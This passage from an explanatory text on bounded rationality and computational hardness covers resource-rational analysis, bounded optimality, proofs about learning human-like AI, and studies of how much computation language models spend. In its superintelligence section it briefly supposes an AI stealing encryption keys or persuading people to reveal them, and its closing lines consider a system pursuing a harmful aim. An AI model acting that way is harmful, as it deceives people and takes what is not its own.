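The best evidence for resource-rational analysis comes from predictions about methods nobody had thought of. Lieder and Griffiths describe a computer search for the best way of choosing between several bets when it takes effort to look up the payoffs. When the stakes were low and one outcome was very likely, the search found a new heuristic, which is to look only at the payoffs for the most likely outcome and take the first bet that pays enough. A follow-up experiment found that people use it for just these bets. In planning tasks, people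 reached about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, although they chose the same operations as the best method only about 55% of the time. But in some visual judgement tasks, people collect more evidence than is optimal.

Lieder and Griffiths present their approach as a method for finding hypotheses and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that they sometimes go from proposing the method to claiming that people are resource-rational. The distinction matters because theorists can revise the costs in the method's last step. If they do so whenever a prediction fails, a good final fit is weak evidence that people make the best use of their resources.

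### Paying for computation or running out of memory

Game theorists have developed two other ways of modelling limited agents, which Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, apply to single decision-makers. One lets the agent choose any program but charges for its complexity, such as its running time. (Fortnow and Santhanam's shrinking payoffs in the factoring game are a charge of this kind.)

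In one of their examples, an agent has to say whether a number is prime. It earns $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and can earn $1 by passing. Suppose the number is chosen at random from those below $2^{40}$ (about a trillion). Fewer than 4% of these numbers are prime, so a program that always answers "not prime" earns about $925 on average without looking at the number. A perfect test would add only about $75, so the agent should skip it if the time it takes is worth more than that.

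Counting computation against an agent's utility also gives value to information that is worthless in ordinary decision theory. Halpern and colleagues imagine a secret worth $1 million in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about the secret, so by the usual calculation nobody should pay to learn them. But at one attempt a second, trying every possible combination takes almost 35,000 years without those digits and 12 days with them.

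The same approach can make apparent biases look sensible. Suppose two jurors hear the same equally reliable witnesses, and each stops listening once one side is two witnesses ahead, because listening further takes more effort than it is likely to be worth. One juror starts with a suspicion worth one witness against the defendant, and the other starts neutral. If the first witness is against the defendant and the next three are in favour, the suspicious juror stops after the first and votes guilty, while the neutral juror hears all four and votes innocent. The suspicious juror would also have voted innocent after hearing all four.

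The other approach imposes no penalty for computation but restricts the agent to a finite automaton, a machine whose only memory is which of a fixed number of internal states it is in. It moves between states as signals arrive. Halpern and colleagues consider an agent who can play safe and get 0, or take a risk that pays 1 in good times and −1 in bad times. Each round, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that times switch between good and bad. The agent never sees its payoff, and it receives one of four signals only when it takes the risk. Signal 1 has a probability of 40% in good times and 10% in bad times, and signal 4 has the reverse probabilities.

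Their automaton has its states in a line. In the lowest state it plays safe, but occasionally it moves up. In every other state it takes the risk, moving one state up after signal 1 and one down after signal 4. It ignores the other two signals, which are weaker evidence about the times. An agent who always knew what the times were would average 0.5 a round, and one who always took the risk would average 0. With five states, the automaton averages more than 0.4. As the number of states grows and changes become rarer at a suitable rate, its average approaches the maximum.

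A person could easily follow this rule, and it resembles the models that best predicted people's choices in a contest with similar tasks. In games, too little memory can even help the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each do better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. If they play a known number of rounds, unlimited players betray each other from the start, because betrayal pays in the last round, hence in the one before, and so on. Players whose automata are too small to count the rounds can't reason from the last one. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that nearly full cooperation can then be an equilibrium. (According to Russell and Subramanian, the result holds for any number of states that is less than exponential in the number of rounds.)

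Halpern and colleagues note that charges can reproduce a limit on memory, for example if the first five states are free and the charge for a sixth exceeds any possible gain. They recommend a charge when the theorist is interested in the costs and an automaton when the details of the method matter. The charge can also reflect how hard a program is to think of. If it covers only running time, the agent in the prime-number example picks the best of all programs given its beliefs about their speed and accuracy, with no charge for finding it. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) offers a more general notation in which an agent's memory is part of the decision problem, so what it remembers can depend on its choices and their costs. The notation makes such models easier to state precisely, but somebody still has to find the best policy.

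### Who finds the best program?

All these theories optimise the agent's program instead of the agent, and finding the best program may be harder than the original problem. For a mail sorter with 40 networks, there are about a trillion sequences in order of accuracy, but Russell and Subramanian's method fills in a table, as we did for the knapsack problem, and needs on the order of a million steps. A sorter that handles six letters a minute processes about three million a year, so the search takes less than one step per letter in the first year. For chess, nobody knows a comparable shortcut for searching the $2^{67{,}108{,}864}$ programs. Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for larger sets of possible programs.

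Their theory doesn't require the agent to carry out this search, because the designer does it beforehand. Lieder and Griffiths say the same about people. They compare their theory, resource-rational analysis, with a 1961 model by the economist George Stigler, in which shoppers weigh the cost of visiting another shop against the money they might save. Stigler's shoppers have to solve this problem themselves, whereas in resource-rational analysis they usually follow a simple rule that evolution, childhood development and learning have already produced.

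This reply answers the charge that the theory asks agents to do the impossible, but it doesn't establish that anyone has found the best program. The designer also has limited time, and evolution's search for good heuristics is intractable in general. The environment changes too, so the best program for last year's mail may be a poor one for this year's. Lieder and Griffiths accept part of this. They relax their formula so that a heuristic only has to be the best given what evolution and experience have revealed about the environment, and they don't expect people to meet even this standard perfectly.

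Bounded optimality therefore raises a problem similar to that of the safe and the burglar. The machine could run the best program, but there may be no feasible way to find it. This is a smaller problem for bounded optimality as a norm than it was for the ideal agent, because we can run two programs on the same machine and tell which is better without knowing the best one. To claim that people or animals are close to the optimum, we also need either a proof that the search was easy in their case or measurements like the 86% in the planning tasks.

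| Replacement for the ideal agent | What speaks for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Type II rationality | It explains why a quick decision can be better than a careful one | Finding the best deliberation can cost more than the decision is worth |
| Bounded optimality | At least one program always meets the standard | The best program may be impossible to find, and may change with the machine |
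| Asymptotic bounded optimality | One program can serve for many deadlines and similar machines | The constant factor may be more than the agent can afford |
| Resource-rational analysis | It has predicted a heuristic that people turned out to use | The theorist can adjust the assumed costs until they fit |
| Charging for computation | It puts a price on information that saves work | If the charge covers only running time, the agent finds the best program at no cost |
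| Finite automata | The rules can be simple enough for a person to follow | They limit memory but ignore the work of designing the automaton |

Anyone who uses one of these replacements has to describe the machine before looking at the behaviour. In the knapsack experiment, people tried out 14 full sets on average. Some penalty per set tried would make 14 the optimal number, and other penalties would make 5 or 50 optimal. The penalty explains the behaviour only if it also predicts how many sets the same people try when the rewards or the time limit change.

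## Judge claims about AI systems that learn

So far, we have asked how hard it is to compute a stated function. Engineers build most current AI systems by collecting examples of good answers and using a training procedure to adjust a large program until its answers resemble the examples. This adds another possible source of hardness, because a fast program may exist even if no fast method can find it.

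In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts sceptics' arguments about language models by the limitation they claim. Language models are programs that learn to produce text one piece at a time. Some sceptics hold that no program could produce human-level language, or that any such program would take too long. Others accept that a fast program exists but doubt that a system could learn it from a feasible amount of data. Still others think that these systems are too simple to represent the right program. For example, a model that sees only the last few words can't add numbers of arbitrary length. A more radical view is that human language isn't computation at all. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of these arguments, once stated precisely, are about learning.

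### Learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that making human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer who can use any machine-learning method, present or future, and can draw error-free examples of human behaviour at will. Each example pairs a situation $s$ with something a person might do in it. They also assume that human behaviour results from a computation, so at least one suitable program exists.

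In the formal version, a situation is a string of $n$ binary digits. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that people might show in situation $s$. A blind guess is therefore human-like with probability $|B_s|/|B|$. (The formula below treats this as the same for every situation.) The problem, AI-by-Learning, gives the engineer a number $K$ and a way of drawing samples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The engineer must find, with probability at least $\delta(n)$, a program $A$ no longer than $K$ such that

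$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\bigl[A(s) \in B_s\bigr] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

Both $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ can be very small, as long as they don't fall below $1/n^d$ for some constant $d$ once $n$ is large. Suppose ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, so a guess succeeds 1% of the time. With $n$ at 10,000 and $\varepsilon(n) = 1/n$, a program that succeeds 1.01% of the time is good enough, and the engineer is allowed to fail to find one in most attempts. The candidate programs may all be fast to run, so the difficulty is entirely in finding a good one.

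### The proof

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here, each sample pairs a string $x$ of $n$ binary digits with a single digit $y$. We also get a size limit $k$ and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some fast program of size at most $k$ always predicts $y$ correctly from $x$, or no program of that size, fast or slow, is right with a probability above

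$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{\,n^{1-c}}}$$

where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The task is to find out which is true. If $n$ is 10,000 and $c$ is one half, the second case allows an advantage over guessing of only about $10^{-30}$. The two cases could hardly be further apart, but the problem is intractable by a result that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022, provided that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms.

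Suppose that some method solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. We treat $x$ as the situation and $y$ as the only human-like behaviour, set $K$ to $k$, and run the method. We then test the program it produces on fresh samples. If a perfect program exists, the method must at least occasionally produce a program that is right, say, 50.01% of the time. If no program of the permitted size beats chance, the method can't produce one that does.

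If the method succeeds in only 1% of its runs, repeating it 1,000 times almost guarantees at least one success. Testing each program on 2.5 billion fresh samples reliably distinguishes 50.01% from 50%. These numbers are large, but they grow only polynomially with $n$. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

The proof depends on the size limit. Even when no program of size $k$ beats chance, a longer one might. A learner that ignored the limit could therefore do well in both cases, and we couldn't use its success to tell them apart. So the proof as stated doesn't exclude a method that needs a much longer program than the shortest suitable one.

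Van Rooij and colleagues argue from the theorem that any attempt to scale up to situations as complex as real life will use an astronomical amount of time and data. They conclude that human-level AI is not inevitable in the foreseeable future, and that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend these conclusions to single abilities such as language and reasoning. Building a mind piece by piece doesn't help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

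### One distribution or all of them

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts the reduction for a learner that must handle every distribution but denies that it shows anything about human behaviour. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities.) The journal that published the theorem also published this objection in 2026.

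When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, $\mathcal{D}$ is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and the only condition is that a fast procedure can draw samples from it. A method could learn well from human behaviour and fail on these other distributions, and the proof would then reach no contradiction. If we instead require the method to succeed on every distribution, the proof works but shows only that no fast method can learn every function that is fast to compute. Theorists have known this, at least in outline, since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

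Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to illustrate the problem. We can replace "human-like behaviour" with "the correct label for an ImageNet photograph" without changing any step of the proof. It would then follow that learning to label the photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The same substitution works for a trivial task, such as telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

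This objection seems decisive against the published proof. The narrower problem needs its own proof, as in the example of the department whose conflicts always form rings, and nobody has given one for learning from human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues have apparently not published a reply.

A repair would be difficult. If the problem contained only the distribution of actual human behaviour, a trivial method could solve it by ignoring the samples and printing a program that behaves like a person. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that such a program exists, so this method exists too, although nobody knows what it would print. A useful theorem would therefore need a family of plausibly human distributions, such as one for each set of languages and customs that a community might develop. Guerzhoy points out that this would first require a precise definition of "human-like".

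One could also defend the theorem by saying that human behaviour is almost arbitrary, because people can follow any instructions. For example, a clerk with a pen, paper and a secret key can encrypt messages, and no learner could predict the results without the key. Guerzhoy replies that the learning problem may become easier if the data include the clerk's intermediate steps, and unnatural if they leave out the key. A learner also doesn't have to learn each set of instructions separately, because a single program that carries out written instructions would cover them all, including new ones.

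The theorem's low standard also makes it less plausible that the theorem applies to real systems. If ten of 50,000 words would naturally continue a sentence, a random guess succeeds 0.02% of the time, and language models do far better. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that systems may succeed in simple situations, but expect this success to disappear as situations become more complex. Researchers could test this by lengthening the situations while keeping the standard fixed, but we can't infer the result from the theorem.

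### What a learner assumes in advance

Suppose each situation has 20 yes-or-no features, so there are about a million possible situations, and the right answer in each is yes or no. A learner that starts out considering every pattern of answers equally likely and then sees 1,000 examples still knows nothing about the right answers in the remaining situations, because every combination of those answers fits the examples.

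Another learner assumes that the answer depends on just one feature. That leaves 40 rules, two for each of the 20 features, because "yes" on a feature can mean either answer. If the features vary randomly and independently, each new example rules out about half of the remaining wrong rules, and after ten examples the chance that any wrong rule survives is below 4%. But if the answer depends on two features together, this learner will never find the right rule.

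Researchers call such assumptions inductive biases. The network that learned ImageNet in 2012 had a useful one, because its design made it look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. The AI-by-Learning theorem allows the engineer to use any bias but requires success on distributions that the bias doesn't fit. Guerzhoy concedes that nobody may ever find the right biases for human-level AI. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that nobody has proved such AI is inevitable.

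### Evolution as a counterexample

In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds that assuming P ≠ NP may beg the question. Physical processes on Earth produced people, who use human-level language. If P ≠ NP makes producing such creatures intractable, then either P = NP or people arose through an exponentially unlikely event. (We might observe such an event because places where it didn't happen have no observers.) Guerzhoy considers it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in so much luck.

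Guerzhoy's own earlier objection provides an easier answer to the argument. Evolution had to succeed only once, not in every case, and one success is compatible with P ≠ NP and does not require an exponentially unlikely event. The argument is therefore a problem mainly for those who insist that producing human-level minds, in particular, is intractable. If they answer that the real world was "friendly" to evolution, as Rich and colleagues suggested for the adaptive toolbox, they need to explain why it isn't also friendly to engineers.

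Evolution doesn't show that engineers will succeed soon, though. It took billions of years and worked across a whole planet. Engineers have much less time, but they can learn from recorded human behaviour, which didn't exist when evolution started.

### Does hardness limit a superintelligence?

A superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything. Hardness results may seem to limit such a system, because the same mathematics would apply to it as to people.

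*A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence* (Besold and Robere, 2013) sensibly treats a hardness proof as setting an upper bound on the size of the problems that a finite system can solve comfortably. For the department with 1,000 applicants, the best practical algorithm would take about $3 \times 10^{41}$ years even at $10^{30}$ steps a second. Greater intelligence would help only if it led to a much better algorithm.

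Besold and Robere also propose a "Tractable AGI thesis", which requires AI models of mental abilities to be fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice. They support it with a theorem that a problem is fixed-parameter tractable exactly when a fast procedure can shrink every input to an equivalent one whose size depends only on the parameter. Buss's rule did this in the Saturday example, reducing a million activities to at most 110 when ten drops were allowed. Besold and Robere note that people in experiments often simplify problems in a similar way. The thesis is reasonable advice for choosing between models, but it doesn't limit what AI systems can achieve, because a system can do useful work with a method that fails on some inputs.

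A system can do better than people without solving every case perfectly. With 100 applicants, a computer finds the best set in a fraction of a second, while people often failed to find the best selection in knapsack problems with only 10 to 12 items. With 1,000 applicants, the computer may never find the best set, but it can still compare far more sets than a person can.

How much a better system can improve on people's results depends on how far people are from the optimum, which is separate from how hard the optimum is to find. In the knapsack experiment, a perfect solver would have improved on people's average result by less than 3%. That might still be enough to win a contest where the best plan takes everything.

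In mathematics, for example, finding out whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-hard in general. But in July 2025, AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Both reached the gold-medal score, which only about a tenth of the contestants did. Doing well on these six problems doesn't mean that the models could find a proof of every provable statement.

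Hardness does protect against a superintelligence when typical inputs are hard, as in encryption. If factoring is as hard as most experts believe, a superintelligent system without a quantum computer couldn't read messages by factoring the keys. It might still steal a key or persuade somebody to reveal one. It would also be unusually good at looking for a faster factoring method, and nobody has proved that none exists.

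### Do language models think longer about harder tasks?

An agent that makes good use of limited computation should use little on easy tasks and more on hard ones where the extra effort is worthwhile. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tested whether language models do this when their training doesn't penalize long answers. The task is like finding which two switches control a lamp. The model receives a record of several trials and the rule, for example that the lamp lights only if both of those switches are on. It can check each pair of switches in turn against the record, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that don't fit.

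Hu and colleagues created 3,000 such puzzles with 3 to 16 switches and ten different rules. They tested two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Next Thinking, and a more ordinary counterpart of each. They used another language model to classify the strategies, and it agreed with human labels on 86 of 100 test answers. With three switches the models mostly checked pairs, and with more switches they moved towards elimination. DeepSeek R1 remained nearly perfect throughout. Its counterpart, V3, did worse on larger puzzles where the lamp lights only when the two switches are in different positions, or only when they are in the same position. When V3 had to answer without writing out any steps, it failed almost immediately.

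DeepSeek R1's answers grew steadily longer with more switches and more trials, so it did use more computation on larger puzzles. Hu and colleagues conclude that models can learn to use computation rationally even if nobody rewards them for saving it. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker. The number of pairs and trials explained only a modest part of the choice of strategy (a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.16), and longer puzzles may produce longer answers anyway. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the length could reflect difficulty in keeping track of information.

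Their explanation for the "exactly one" rule is also doubtful. They say the Qwen models hardly ever used elimination under that rule because each trial rules out fewer pairs. Suppose there are 16 switches, which make 120 possible pairs, and 8 of them are on. Under the "both" rule, a lit lamp leaves 28 pairs and a dark one leaves 92. Under the "exactly one" rule, a lit lamp leaves 64 and a dark one leaves 56. If every pair is equally likely to be correct, a trial leaves 77 pairs on average under the "both" rule and only 60 under the "exactly one" rule. The average trial is therefore more informative under the "exactly one" rule, though elimination may still be harder to carry out.

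These puzzles also cannot show how models cope with intractable problems. Hu and colleagues give a bound of $T \times N^2$ steps for $N$ switches and $T$ trials, which is polynomial, even though they say that no known algorithm solves the task in polynomial time in general. With 16 switches and 12 trials, checking every pair takes at most 1,440 comparisons.

In *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, Yin and Feng (2026) propose a way to reduce waste in computer programming: an agent should estimate what a task requires, try the smallest reasonable plan, and look further only if a test fails. In a simulation of 121 edits, this approach used 85% fewer resources than reading every file first, and 16% fewer than a method that searched for relevant files. The simulation tested only fixed sets of rules, with no language model, so we can't infer from these figures how language models behave.

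They also ran a small test in which a real model, GPT-4o, made five changes to an existing software library under three different instructions, three times each. The table shows the average number of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. The minimum is the number of tokens in the files that the change requires.

| Change | Minimum | "Be thorough" | Ordinary instructions | "Estimate first" |
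|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version number | 212 | 4,708 | 4,542 | 4,121 |
| Number of the supported standard | 214 | 4,682 | 4,577 | 5,356 |
| A name used in two files | 2,712 | 35,228 | 34,000 | 45,991 |
| A name used in two files, one of them large | 9,975 | 99,555 | 116,406 | 76,058 |
| A name used in three files, one of them easy to miss | 10,065 | 348,884 | 259,866 | 270,990 |

Under ordinary instructions, GPT-4o used 12 to 26 times the minimum, while the minimum varied by a factor of almost 50. Its effort therefore roughly followed the size of the task. Not all of the excess is waste, because an agent's count can include the same text again each time it calls the model. The minimum also reflects file length more than the difficulty of the change, since renaming something in a long file can be easy.

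Telling the model to estimate first saved only 4% of tokens compared with ordinary instructions, and on two of the five changes it used the most tokens. The model succeeded in all 15 runs under ordinary instructions, 14 when told to estimate first and 12 when told to be thorough. Two of the four failures happened because the provider limited how much text the model could process. Yin and Feng rightly call this a case study, because it covers one model and few runs.

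### AI systems as expected-utility maximisers

The four premises of the argument against ideal agents are easier to check for an AI system than for a brain. Engineers can measure how many steps a language model takes for each token and limit how many tokens it writes, so they know the most computation it can use. If choosing the best action is NP-hard, P and NP differ, and the system has only polynomial time, it can't choose the best action on every input, however well it was trained.

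Training doesn't remove this limit, and is itself a search that can be intractable. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of three artificial neurons can fit a given set of examples. Engineers still train networks with billions of adjustable numbers, because they need a network that works well on their data, not a method that finds the best network for any data. The success of training in practice is therefore not evidence that the resulting network is optimal.

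We can often still make the weaker claim that an AI system chooses like a maximiser on the inputs it usually receives. Suppose engineers train a scheduling assistant to keep as many activities as possible, and it learns to always pick the activity that ends first. As long as activities clash only because of their times, every plan it makes is the best possible, so nobody can tell it from an ideal agent by its plans. If some activities also clash because two drivers share a car, the same rule may keep far fewer activities than possible. To predict this, we have to know the rule the assistant learned, not just what its training rewarded.

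Inferring a utility function from a system's past behaviour is also risky. Two functions can agree on every past choice and differ on the next, as with the consumers whose purchases fit both an easy and a hard utility function. Someone who models an AI system as a maximiser should therefore say which utility function they mean and on which tasks the system comes close to maximising it. They should then test the system on larger tasks and on tasks with a different structure.

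A system's inability to maximise exactly is no reason to consider it safe. If its aim is harmful, a plan that achieves 90% of that aim may do nearly as much damage as the best plan and can be much easier to find.
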